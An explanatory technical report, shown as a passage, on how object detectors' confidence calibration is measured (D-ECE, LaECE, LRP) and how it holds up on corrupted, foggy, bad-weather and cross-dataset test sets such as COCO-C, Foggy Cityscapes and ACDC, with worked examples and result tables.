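# How object detectors' confidence holds up under weather, image corruption and geographic shift

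## What does it mean for a detector's confidence to be wrong, and what is a dataset shift?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Driver-assistance systems, automated vehicles and some medical-imaging tools depend on detectors, and the software that receives the boxes tends to treat the score as a probability. On that reading, about nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 should be correct. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often its boxes are correct.

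A detector that is well calibrated on one set of images may be poorly calibrated on another. A driving detector might be trained on photographs from certain cities, cameras and seasons, then used in fog or in a country where delivery vans look different. Accuracy nearly always drops after such a shift, but the confidence scores may not drop by a matching amount. Researchers test this by running the same detector on different images and measuring both accuracy and calibration. The measures commonly used in these tests are easy to confuse, and they can give quite different numbers for the same boxes.

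### What a detector returns, and when a box is correct

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detection across datasets, represents a detector's output as a set of triples, each with a box, a class and a score. The number of triples varies with the image, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per image. A detector should return no boxes for an empty road, and when it misses an object, it returns neither a box nor a score for that object.

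A predicted box almost never matches the true box exactly, so evaluators check whether the two overlap enough. They measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A square shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5 with the original. *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift*, by Munir, Khan and colleagues, gives the usual rule that a box is correct if its class is right and its IoU reaches a set threshold, often 0.5. Each real object can be matched to only one box, so a second box on the same car counts as a false positive.

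A hypothetical car detector returns 100 boxes on a test set of 80 cars, and 60 of the boxes are correct. Its precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, is 0.6. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 60 out of 80, or 0.75.

Precision and recall both change with the number of low-scoring boxes one keeps. Average precision (AP) doesn't depend on a single score cut-off. To compute it, the evaluator lowers the cut-off step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. AP@0.5 is AP at a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while the standard metric for COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, averages AP over several IoU thresholds.

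One weakness of AP that matters for confidence is that extra boxes with very low scores do not reduce it, so a detector can output many of them without penalty. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania counted 86.4 boxes per image from ATSS, a standard detector, on COCO, where the average image holds 7.3 objects. A driving system could not use output with so many extra boxes.

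The Localisation-Recall-Precision error (LRP) deals with this by counting false alarms, misses and loose boxes together. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) introduced it, and *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) gives the compact form:

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{1}{N_{TP}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N_{TP}} E_{loc}(i) + N_{FP} + N_{FN}\right)$$

Here $N_{TP}$ is the number of correct boxes, $N_{FP}$ the number of false alarms and $N_{FN}$ the number of missed objects. $E_{loc}$ is the looseness of a correct box, which runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for a box that only just passes the IoU threshold. Each false alarm and each miss adds 1. If the 60 correct boxes of the invented detector have an IoU of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, each has a looseness of (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. LRP is then (24 + 40 + 20)/120 = 0.70, where lower is better.

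LRP also splits into parts that are easy to interpret. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues split the LRP of Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested. The parts correspond to 77.3% of objects found, 89.9% precision and an average IoU of 81.2%.

### When the score is wrong

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it should be right on 80% of the pictures it labels with confidence 0.8. Accuracy can't be calculated from a detector's final boxes alone, so *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) uses precision instead. Of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, 90 should be correct. Recall would not work because missed objects have no score to check.

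Calibration concerns only the boxes that the detector returns. A detector that misses half the pedestrians after dark can still be perfectly calibrated on the ones it finds, so a calibration figure needs an accuracy figure next to it.

A detector is overconfident when its precision is lower than its confidence scores, and underconfident when its precision is higher. Evaluators usually check for this with a reliability diagram. They sort the detected boxes into bins by score (0.0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plot each bin's precision as a bar. If the detector is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal show overconfidence, and bars above it show underconfidence. A detector can be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

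The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. With $n$ boxes in all and $n_j$ of them in bin $j$,

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(j) - \text{conf}(j)\bigr|$$

where $\text{prec}(j)$ is the precision in the bin and $\text{conf}(j)$ the average score. Suppose the invented detector gave 60 of its boxes a score of 0.9, and 48 of those are correct. Precision in that bin is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The other 40 boxes have a score of 0.5, and 12 of them are correct, so precision is 0.3 and the gap is 0.2. Weighted by the share of boxes in each bin, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. Many papers multiply by 100 and would print 14.

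Several things about this number deserve caution:

- It has no sign. A D-ECE of 0.14 may come from scores that are too high or too low, and the two faults have different effects in a vehicle.
- It is blind to usefulness. Had the invented detector given every box a score of 0.6, its D-ECE would be exactly zero, since 60 of the 100 boxes are correct. Nobody could then tell its good boxes from its bad ones.
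- It depends on the IoU threshold. Küppers and colleagues measured Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on ordinary COCO images. With a threshold of 0.6 the error was 19.2%, and with 0.75 it was 32.5%. The stricter rule turned many correct boxes into false alarms, so precision fell while the scores stayed put.
- It depends on the bins, and on which boxes survive the operating threshold, the confidence below which a deployed detector discards its boxes.

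Küppers and colleagues also proposed a fuller version that sorts boxes by position and size as well as score. Most tests under shift, including those by Munir and colleagues, use the score-only version.

### Adding the fit of the box

D-ECE counts a box with an IoU of 0.51 as just as correct as one with an IoU of 0.95. Oksuz and colleagues objected that two detectors with the same precision may place their boxes with very different accuracy, and that a score that ignores this difference leaves out half of the detector's job. For a car, this matters because the edge of the box helps show whether a cyclist is inside the lane or beside it.

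Their answer was the localisation-aware calibration error, LaECE. It requires the score to equal precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

$$\text{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j} \frac{n^c_j}{n^c}\,\bigl|\text{conf}^c(j) - \text{prec}^c(j)\times\overline{\text{IoU}}^c(j)\bigr|$$

The superscript $c$ marks the class. Averaging over the $K$ classes keeps cars, which are everywhere, from drowning out trams.

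Kuzucu and colleagues kept the idea but objected to its IoU threshold. In their example, a detector has put boxes on two cars in a street scene, with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, the second box counts as a false alarm, so under LaECE its score should be 0, as though no car were there. They set the threshold to 0, which simplifies the requirement so that the score should equal the IoU.

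$$\text{LaECE}_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j} \frac{n^c_j}{n^c}\,\bigl|\text{conf}^c(j) - \overline{\text{IoU}}^c_{all}(j)\bigr|$$

The average now runs over all boxes in the bin, and a box that matches no object has an IoU of 0.

The invented detector shows how much the three measures can differ. Its correct boxes have an IoU of 0.8, as before. The 12 wrong boxes in the top bin each overlap a missed car with an IoU of 0.4, and the 28 wrong boxes in the lower bin do not overlap any object.

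| Score | Boxes | Correct | Precision (gap) | Precision × IoU (gap) | Average IoU of all boxes (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.64 (0.26) | 0.72 (0.18) |
| 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.24 (0.26) | 0.24 (0.26) |
| Error | | | D-ECE 0.14 | LaECE 0.26 | LaECE0 0.21 |

A D-ECE from one paper should never be compared with a LaECE from another. Both metrics are still in use, and *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D object detectors, reports them together.

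Detectors with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration, even without a dataset shift. Kuzucu and colleagues tested 14 detectors on held-out COCO images using their original scores, and found calibration errors (LaECE0) from 10.6% to 34.4%. The worst, UP-DETR, was strongly overconfident. Its AP was 42.9, close to PAA's 43.2, but its LaECE0 was 34.4% compared with PAA's 15.9%.

### What a wrong score does in a vehicle

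Underconfidence does its harm at the operating threshold, which is the first check applied to a score. If fog lowers a real pedestrian's score from 0.6 to 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3, the box is discarded and later components have no record of it.

Boxes that pass the threshold usually go to a tracker, which links them across frames to follow moving objects. Many trackers start a new track only from a high-scoring box, so an overconfident false alarm can lead the tracker to report a position and speed for a car that isn't there.

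Sensor fusion, which combines the camera with radar or lidar, is more vulnerable to inaccurate confidence scores because it may treat them as actual probabilities. A simple fusion rule, which assumes independent sensors and even prior odds, converts each score to odds and multiplies them. If the camera's detector gives 0.9 for a car ahead (odds of 9) and the radar software gives 0.2 (odds of 0.25), the product is 2.25, a probability of 0.69, and the system accepts the car. But if only 60% of the camera's 0.9 boxes are correct in rain, the camera's odds should be 1.5, which gives a product of 0.375 and a probability of 0.27. The inflated camera score therefore led the system to accept a car that probably wasn't there.

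The planner, which chooses the car's speed and path, has to weigh the chance that an obstacle is real against the harm of braking needlessly. Confidence scores that are too high lead to hard braking for shadows, while scores that are too low keep the car at speed towards a person. The error's position in the image also matters. Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error grew towards the image boundary, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears.

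Some designs let the system reject a whole scene and hand it to a human. Oksuz and colleagues base that decision on the detector's own scores, by averaging the uncertainty (one minus the score) of the three most confident boxes. A shift that inflates the scores could therefore also stop the system from rejecting scenes it should hand over.

Describing these mechanisms is much easier than determining how much harm a given D-ECE causes on the road. The calibration papers above mostly evaluate only the detected boxes. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) also studies how recalibrated scores affect an object tracker.

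### Dataset shift

A dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data (the source) and that of the data the detector is used on (the target). Deshmukh and colleagues write these distributions over images and their labels as $P_S$ and $P_T$, so a shift means that $P_T \neq P_S$.

A detector's confidence can be wrong on a new dataset for several reasons, four of which lie in the data. The look of the images can change through weather, light or a different camera while the objects stay the same, which is called covariate shift. The mix of classes can change, as when one city has more pedestrians than another. The context can change, with objects appearing at other sizes, in denser traffic or against other backgrounds. The labels can also change, because the people who annotated the target dataset drew tighter boxes or divided the classes differently.

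Differences in labeling make calibration harder to measure. Tighter boxes in the target labels can lower the IoU of predictions and therefore the precision, so the calibration error could change even if the street scenes are the same.

Whether conditions count as a dataset shift depends on the detector's training images. Fog is not a shift for a detector trained on plenty of foggy images, but a sunny afternoon in an unfamiliar city can be a large one.

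A dataset shift can occur within an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather, light and traffic, in which the system is designed to work. The training set may not cover all of these conditions. If the ODD includes light rain but the training images are all dry, light rain is a dataset shift even though the system is supposed to handle it. When a shift takes the system outside the ODD, it is supposed to hand over control or stop.

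Under shift, a well-calibrated detector's confidence should fall along with its precision. In the earlier example, 48 of the 60 boxes scored at 0.9 were correct, a gap of 0.1. Suppose fog cuts the number of correct boxes to 30, which lowers precision to 0.5. If the scores stay at 0.9, the gap grows to 0.4. If the scores also fall to 0.5, the gap is zero, and the detector is better calibrated than it was in clear weather, although it makes more mistakes. Both outcomes are possible, and the tests show which one happens.

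### Where the question came from

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on distorted versions of two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The distortions were of 16 kinds at five intensities each, giving 80 corrupted versions in all. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the intensity rose, whichever method of estimating uncertainty was used. For the plain ImageNet network, the median calibration error across the corrupted versions was 0.102, and a quarter of the versions had an error above 0.164. Temperature scaling, a correction fitted on clean held-out images, kept the error low at mild intensities, but the error rose as the corruption grew. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues concluded that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data, and this became the starting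 point for work on detectors.

It describes the networks of its time, though. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) still found that calibration error generally rose with shift, but less so for newer designs such as the Vision Transformer. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the reverse trend in three recent classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. These are underconfident on clean images. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets some of that underconfidence, so their calibration error falls even as they become less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, a shifted test set of real photographs, their calibration error dropped by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add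 that findings from artificial corruption may not hold on realistic shifts. In their eight tasks, classifiers that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

How much of this applies to detectors is debatable. Oksuz and colleagues believe that detectors avoid drastic overconfidence on unfamiliar images because they see up to a thousand times more background patches than object patches during training. They may be right about extreme overconfidence, though UP-DETR was still badly overconfident on familiar images. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that a shift disturbs both steps of detection, finding candidate regions and then classifying them. If the detector never proposes a region for an object, no later correction of the scores can recover it.

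## How are the shifted test sets made?

To test a detector under shift, researchers need labelled images that differ from its training data in some known way. They can alter clean images in software, take photographs in bad conditions, or use a dataset that someone else collected in another place. Altered images keep the same objects, positions and labels, so any loss of accuracy must come from the change in appearance. Photographs of snowy streets also differ from clear-weather ones in traffic and road layout, and a dataset from another place usually involves a different camera and different annotators.

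### The full corruption benchmark

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues built a widely used set of corrupted images for detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). They started from synthetic corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classifiers and rewrote the code to accept images of any size. They then ran it on the test images of PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. The corrupted versions are called PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

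The 15 corruptions fall into four families:

- Noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise) scatters random errors over the pixels.
- Blur covers defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather covers snow, frost, fog and extra brightness. The family has no rain and no darkness.
- Digital corruptions are lower contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, so each clean image has 75 corrupted versions. Severity is a setting in the code with no physical unit, so fog at severity 3 does not correspond to a visibility in metres. It may also do more or less damage than noise at severity 3.

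The software adds weather effects to an existing photograph. For frost, it adds crops from pictures of frost. For snow, it uses a motion-blur routine to smear the flakes into streaks. For fog, it adds a layer over the whole image. The code works on any photograph and uses no distance measurements, so it can't make a far car fainter than a near one, as real fog would.

Michaelis and colleagues asked developers not to train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector handles distortions it was not trained on. They supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning.

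The main score is the mean performance under corruption, the average of AP over all 75 combinations:

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{AP}_{c,s}$$

Here $\text{AP}_{c,s}$ is the detector's AP on the images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Dividing mPC by the AP on clean images gives the share of accuracy that the detector keeps. For Faster R-CNN, trained on the clean images of each dataset, the results were:

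| Dataset | AP on clean images | Mean AP under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (AP@0.5) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Performance dropped most on the street scenes, and Michaelis and colleagues point to their many small objects as a reason. Once noise or blur has removed the detail, a pedestrian who covers a few dozen pixels gives a detector little information.

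On COCO, a larger backbone (the part of the network that turns the image into features) raised clean and corrupted accuracy by about the same amount. Faster R-CNN with the largest backbone fell from 41.3 AP on clean images to 23.4 on corrupted ones, a loss of 17.9 points. The smallest version lost 18.1, so the better detector kept a larger share of its clean accuracy. Improving the later stages, which draw and classify the boxes, raised clean accuracy, but the detectors still kept only about half of it on corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that the later stages can't recover information the backbone has already lost.

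The drop in performance also depended little on how much the pixels changed. Fog and brightness alter nearly the whole image but preserve its local structure, and detectors handled them fairly well. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but reduced performance drastically. This suggests that detectors rely heavily on fine texture, and a training experiment supports that interpretation. When Michaelis and colleagues added a copy of every Cityscapes training image repainted in the style of a random painting, mean AP under corruption rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while AP on clean images barely changed.

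These are all accuracy results. The benchmark has no calibration score, so later researchers had to decide how to measure calibration on corrupted images.

### One random corruption per image

Several calibration papers test on a much smaller set, Cor-COCO, which holds one corrupted copy of each of the 5,000 COCO validation images. According to the supplement to their 2022 paper, Munir and colleagues chose each corruption at random from 19 kinds, then a severity at random from 1 to 5. The 19 kinds are presumably the benchmark's 15 plus its four extras. *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) and *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan, 2023) use much the same method.

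Results on Cor-COCO and COCO-C are not comparable, even for the same detector. AP on COCO-C is the average of 75 separate APs, one for each combination of corruption and severity. AP on Cor-COCO is a single value computed from the pooled boxes of every corruption and severity. In *Cal-DETR*, the uncalibrated Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, fell from 44.0 AP on clean COCO to 23.9 on Cor-COCO, keeping 54%. This doesn't show that it is more robust than Faster R-CNN, which kept 50% on COCO-C, because the two percentages come from different calculations on different images.

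The difference between averaging over conditions and pooling their images matters even more for calibration error, because opposite errors can cancel in a pooled set. Suppose a detector gives every box a score of 0.6, and 40% of the boxes are correct in noisy images and 80% in foggy ones, with equally many boxes from each. The detector is overconfident in noise and underconfident in fog, and its D-ECE is 0.2 in both, so the average is also 0.2. In the pooled set, 60% of the boxes are correct, so D-ECE is zero.

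Pooling also gives less weight to the images that are hardest for the detector. An image so blurred that the detector returns no boxes adds nothing to D-ECE. Calculating the error separately for each corruption gives heavy blur as much weight as light fog.

If each image gets one randomly drawn corruption, the results cannot show which corruption did the harm, because 19 kinds at five severities make 95 combinations and 5,000 images leave about 53 for each. Groups that make their own random draws will also test on slightly different images.

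Test sets called "corrupted COCO" can also differ in how the images were corrupted. In 2022, Munir and colleagues made a second test set by adding fog at one fixed severity to every image. Their one-stage detector scored 50.5 mAP@0.5 on clean images, 37.6 on the fog-only set and 27.9 on the random set.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Labelled photographs of real fog are hard to collect. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, could gather only 101 for their real test set, Foggy Driving. For a larger set they added fog to the clear street scenes of Cityscapes, using the standard optical model of daytime fog. For each pixel,

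$$I = J\,t + L\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

$J$ is the pixel's colour in the clear image and $I$ is its colour in fog. $L$ is the atmospheric light, the pale colour of the fog, and is the same across the whole image. The transmission $t$ is the share of light from the object that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance $d$ to the object in metres and on the attenuation coefficient $\beta$, which sets how dense the fog is.

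With β = 0.02 per metre and an object 50 m away, βd is 1 and $t = e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. This means 37% of the object's light arrives, and atmospheric light makes up the other 63% of the mixture. If a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, the wall behind has 140, and the atmospheric light has 220, the coat becomes 154 and the wall 191, which reduces the difference between them from 100 to 37. At 10 m, 82% of the light would arrive and the pedestrian would stand out clearly.

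Sakaridis and colleagues define visibility as the greatest distance at which at least 5% of the light arrives, which works out at 2.996/β. Michaelis and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, trained on clear Cityscapes images, on three fog levels:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | AP | Share of clear-weather AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 30.2 | 83% |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 25.1 | 69% |
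| 0.02 | about 150 m | 18.7 | 51% |

The calibration papers do not always specify the fog level. In *Cal-DETR*, Munir and colleagues use the 500 validation images with what they call severe fog. They give no β, but it is most likely 0.02, the thickest of the three levels. Pathiraja and colleagues mention the three levels but do not state which one their results refer to. Faster R-CNN loses 17% of its accuracy at the lightest level and 49% at the thickest, so a calibration error "on Foggy Cityscapes" means little without β.

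Most of the work in making Foggy Cityscapes went into the distance $d$. Each scene was photographed by two side-by-side cameras, and software estimates depth from the offset between the two images, but the estimates have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues split each image into about 2,000 small patches, fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough reliable depth values, and gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby fitted patch of similar colour. They then converted depth to distance, computed $t$, and smoothed $t$ using the clear image as a guide.

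A follow-up by the same group, *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene* (2018), reports that the original method handles edges between near and far objects less well than the new one, and sometimes copies surface colour patterns into the fog. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) attributes the artifacts to inaccurate depth and avoids them by adding fog to computer-generated scenes whose depth is exact. These faults could affect a detector's results because it has to place its boxes at object edges, but these papers don't measure by how much. The fog model also assumes daytime and equally thick fog everywhere.

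Foggy Cityscapes uses the labels from the clear images. A car completely hidden by fog is still labeled, so missing it lowers a detector's recall but doesn't change its D-ECE.

### Real bad weather and darkness

*BDD100K* (2018) introduced 100,000 driving videos. Annotators drew boxes around objects from ten categories in one frame of each video, and tagged the frame with one of six weather conditions, one of six types of scene and one of three times of day. Researchers can use the tags to train a detector on clear daytime images and test it on the rest.

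The collection has many images of night driving but almost none of fog. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports that 40% of the collection's detection images were taken at night. Michaelis and colleagues found only 13 foggy images among the 10,000 in the validation set and left fog out of their test.

Michaelis and colleagues tested detectors in rain, in snow and at night. They drew 725 validation images for each of clear, rainy and snowy weather, keeping the sets the same size because AP tends to fall as a test set grows. Faster R-CNN, trained on clear-weather images, scored 27.8 AP in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. A version trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

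Michaelis and colleagues note that images tagged as rainy often show only wet roads, with no rain falling, so the result for rain does not show that rain is harmless. The tags in general may be hard to judge from a single frame. When the BDD100K team trained a network to predict them, it got only 50% to 60% right on average.

ACDC is a smaller set made for bad conditions. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool drove through Switzerland, mostly in cities, for several days with a camera on the car and recorded fog, night, rain and snow separately. They recorded fog, for example, in daytime without rain or snow. They kept only the stretches where the condition was intense and picked 4,006 images, about 1,000 per condition, each at least 20 seconds or 50 metres from the next. They also drove every route again in clear daytime weather and used GPS to match each image to a clear one.

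Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then used a clear image of the same place and the surrounding video to fill in what they had left blank and correct mistakes. Each image took 3.3 hours on average. Missed labels distort measurements of calibration as well as accuracy. If an annotator overlooks a car in thick fog and the detector finds it, the box counts as a false alarm, and the detector looks more overconfident than it is.

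The paper by Sakaridis and colleagues describes labels that give a class to every pixel, but a detection test needs a box around each object. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC with boxes for cars, buses, trucks and people. They list 490 images of fog, 496 of snow and 487 of night, close to the roughly 500 per condition that ACDC released with public labels. But they also list 1,661 images of rain, and the whole original set has only 1,000, so the rain results can't come from the original ACDC images alone and need some caution.

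Mahin and colleagues have only 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night, so a handful of boxes can change the scores for those classes a lot. Their foggy ACDC images also show different roads and come from a different camera than their clear BDD100K images, so a fall in accuracy or a rise in calibration error could come from the fog, the roads or the camera.

DAWN, introduced by Kenk and Hassaballah in *DAWN* (2020), covers fog, snow, rain and sandstorms. It contains 1,000 real traffic images with boxes around the vehicles and other objects. *In Rain or Shine* (2022) shows examples of finer weather types in the dataset, such as haze, mist and a dust tornado. The released files hold 1,027 images and have no official division into training and test sets, according to Taylor, Picón and Dhakal in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Every group that fits anything on DAWN must therefore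 make its own split, so scores from different papers may refer to different images. With about 250 images per weather type, there is also little data for each bin of a calibration measure.

### Testing on another dataset

Researchers can also create a shift without any bad weather by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. They commonly train on the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes and test on BDD100K, but papers use different BDD100K images. In *Cal-DETR*, Munir and colleagues kept only the daylight images of the validation set, about 5,200, which removes most of the effect of darkness. Pathiraja and colleagues describe using the validation set and mention no such filter. If their test included the night images, it measured the combined effect of a change in place and light.

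Other pairings use only the car class. Detectors can be trained on KITTI or Sim10k and tested on Cityscapes, which shows real streets. KITTI also shows road scenes but has a different camera setup, and Sim10k consists of 10,000 computer-generated images.

Testing a detector on a different dataset requires matching that dataset's labels to the ones the detector was trained on. Oksuz and colleagues did this for two large test sets, Obj45K and BDD45K. Obj45K is for testing detectors trained on COCO and contains 45,000 images from Objects365, a general collection with 365 classes to COCO's 80. COCO labels wheelchairs as chairs, but Objects365 gives them their own class, so they mapped both "chair" and "wheelchair" in Objects365 to COCO's "chair". They could not confidently match 25 classes, such as "flask", which might or might not be a COCO "bottle", so they dropped every image that contained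 one.

BDD45K tests detectors trained on nuImages, a driving dataset, and contains 45,000 images from BDD100K with three classes: pedestrian, vehicle and bicycle. BDD100K annotators drew separate boxes around a cyclist and the bicycle, while nuImages annotators drew one box around both. Without a correction, a detector that learned to draw one box might be marked wrong. Oksuz and colleagues matched riders to bicycles and motorcycles by overlap, merged each pair into one box, and removed images with an unclear match. They then checked more than 2,500 images by hand.

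Oksuz and colleagues also made three corrupted copies of every image in the two sets, at severities 1, 3 and 5, choosing the corruption at random from 15 types. Evaluators can therefore measure how calibration changes with severity, but the results pool all types of corruption. At severity 5, some cars and birds are no longer visible, so a detector is not penalised for rejecting such an image as too uncertain.

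### The test sets side by side

| Test set | Source images | Real or simulated | Size | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C | COCO validation set | Simulated | 5,000 images, 75 versions of each | COCO boxes |
| Cor-COCO | COCO validation set | Simulated | 5,000 images, one random corruption each | COCO boxes |
| Cityscapes-C | Cityscapes validation set | Simulated | 500 images, 75 versions of each | Cityscapes labels |
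| Foggy Cityscapes | Cityscapes | Simulated fog on real scenes | 20,550 images in all; detector tests use 500 per fog level | Cityscapes labels from the clear images |
| BDD100K | Driving videos | Real | 10,000 validation images, about 5,200 of them in the daylight subset | Boxes and condition tags by its annotators |
| ACDC | Drives in Switzerland | Real | 4,006 images | Pixel labels, checked against clear images of the same place |
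| DAWN | Traffic scenes | Real | 1,000 images in the paper, 1,027 in the release | Boxes by its annotators |
| Obj45K | Objects365 validation set | Real | 45,000 images, 237,000 objects | Objects365 boxes, matched to COCO classes |
| BDD45K | BDD100K training and validation sets | Real | 45,000 images, 543,000 objects | BDD100K boxes, with riders and bicycles merged |

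## What happens to confidence on corrupted COCO and Cityscapes?

Corrupting the test images reduces a detector's accuracy by a quarter to a half, depending on the images and how the loss is measured. An uncalibrated detector's calibration error changes by less than three points, and it falls about as often as it rises. Most of these results come from one of two experimental designs, which use different detectors, keep different boxes and measure error differently.

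### The two designs

Munir and colleagues (2022) tested TCD, an extra training loss that pushes confidence towards correctness. They added it to FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts a class and a box at every position of a grid laid over the image. FCOS learns with the focal loss, which gives little weight to easy examples such as empty sky. They trained the detector on Cityscapes, KITTI or Sim10k for the main experiments and on COCO for the supplement. Plain FCOS, which served only as the baseline, was already poorly calibrated on clean images, with a D-ECE of 15.1% on Cityscapes and 24.0% on COCO.

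Munir and colleagues measure calibration with D-ECE and accuracy with AP@0.5. Kuzucu and colleagues place that paper in a group of studies that usually compute D-ECE only on boxes scored 0.3 or higher, but AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes of each image. The two metrics therefore cover different sets of boxes from the same detector.

In their 2024 study, Kuzucu and colleagues trained one Deformable DETR on COCO and another on Cityscapes, both with ResNet-50, a mid-sized backbone. Deformable DETR is a transformer that starts from a fixed number of learned slots, each of which outputs one box with a score. Neither dataset has public test labels, so they split each validation set at random into two parts. They chose the operating threshold that gave the lowest LRP on the first part and measured everything on the second. They made their COCO-C and Cityscapes-C by corrupting the images in the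 second part, so these sets hold fewer images than the full benchmarks of the same names.

The threshold comes from clean images and stays the same on the corrupted ones, just as a deployed detector's threshold stays fixed when an image is blurred.

Kuzucu and colleagues measure calibration with LaECE0, using 25 score bins, and with a stricter relative, the localisation-aware adaptive calibration error:

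$$\text{LaACE}_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n^c}\sum_{i=1}^{n^c}\bigl|\hat p_i - \text{IoU}_i\bigr|$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the score of box $i$, and $\text{IoU}_i$ is its overlap with the object it matches, or 0 if it matches none. In LaECE0, scores that are too high and too low can cancel out if their boxes fall in the same bin. LaACE0 avoids this by averaging the absolute difference between each box's score and its own IoU.

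Their LRP also appears to use an IoU threshold of 0, so a badly placed box counts as partly right. With a threshold of 0.5, the same detector's LRP on clean COCO is 66.3 instead of 57.3.

| | Munir and colleagues, 2022 | Kuzucu and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | FCOS | Deformable DETR (ResNet-50) |
| Training data | Cityscapes, KITTI, Sim10k or COCO | COCO or Cityscapes |
| Calibration | D-ECE | LaECE0 and LaACE0 |
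| Accuracy | AP@0.5 | LRP |
| Boxes that count | Usually score of 0.3 or higher for D-ECE, top 100 per image for AP | Score above the threshold with the lowest LRP on clean images |
| Corrupted images | COCO with fog, COCO with random corruptions | COCO-C, Cityscapes-C |

Both groups also tested on Foggy Cityscapes and on images from other datasets.

The Cityscapes detectors of the two designs also differ in how they were trained. Earlier studies trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes with a schedule meant for COCO, which has about 40 times as many training images. Kuzucu and colleagues trained it four times longer and on larger images. On clean Cityscapes, this raised AP from 26.8 to 36.1 and cut D-ECE from 13.8% to 2.9%. None of the corruption tests below changes an uncalibrated detector's calibration error by as much.

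### Deformable DETR on COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

For the uncalibrated detector, Kuzucu and colleagues found:

| Test images | LaECE0 | LaACE0 | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 12.7 | 27.1 | 57.3 |
| COCO-C | 14.6 | 28.7 | 71.5 |
| Cityscapes, clean | 20.3 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| Cityscapes-C | 21.4 | 25.6 | 80.2 |

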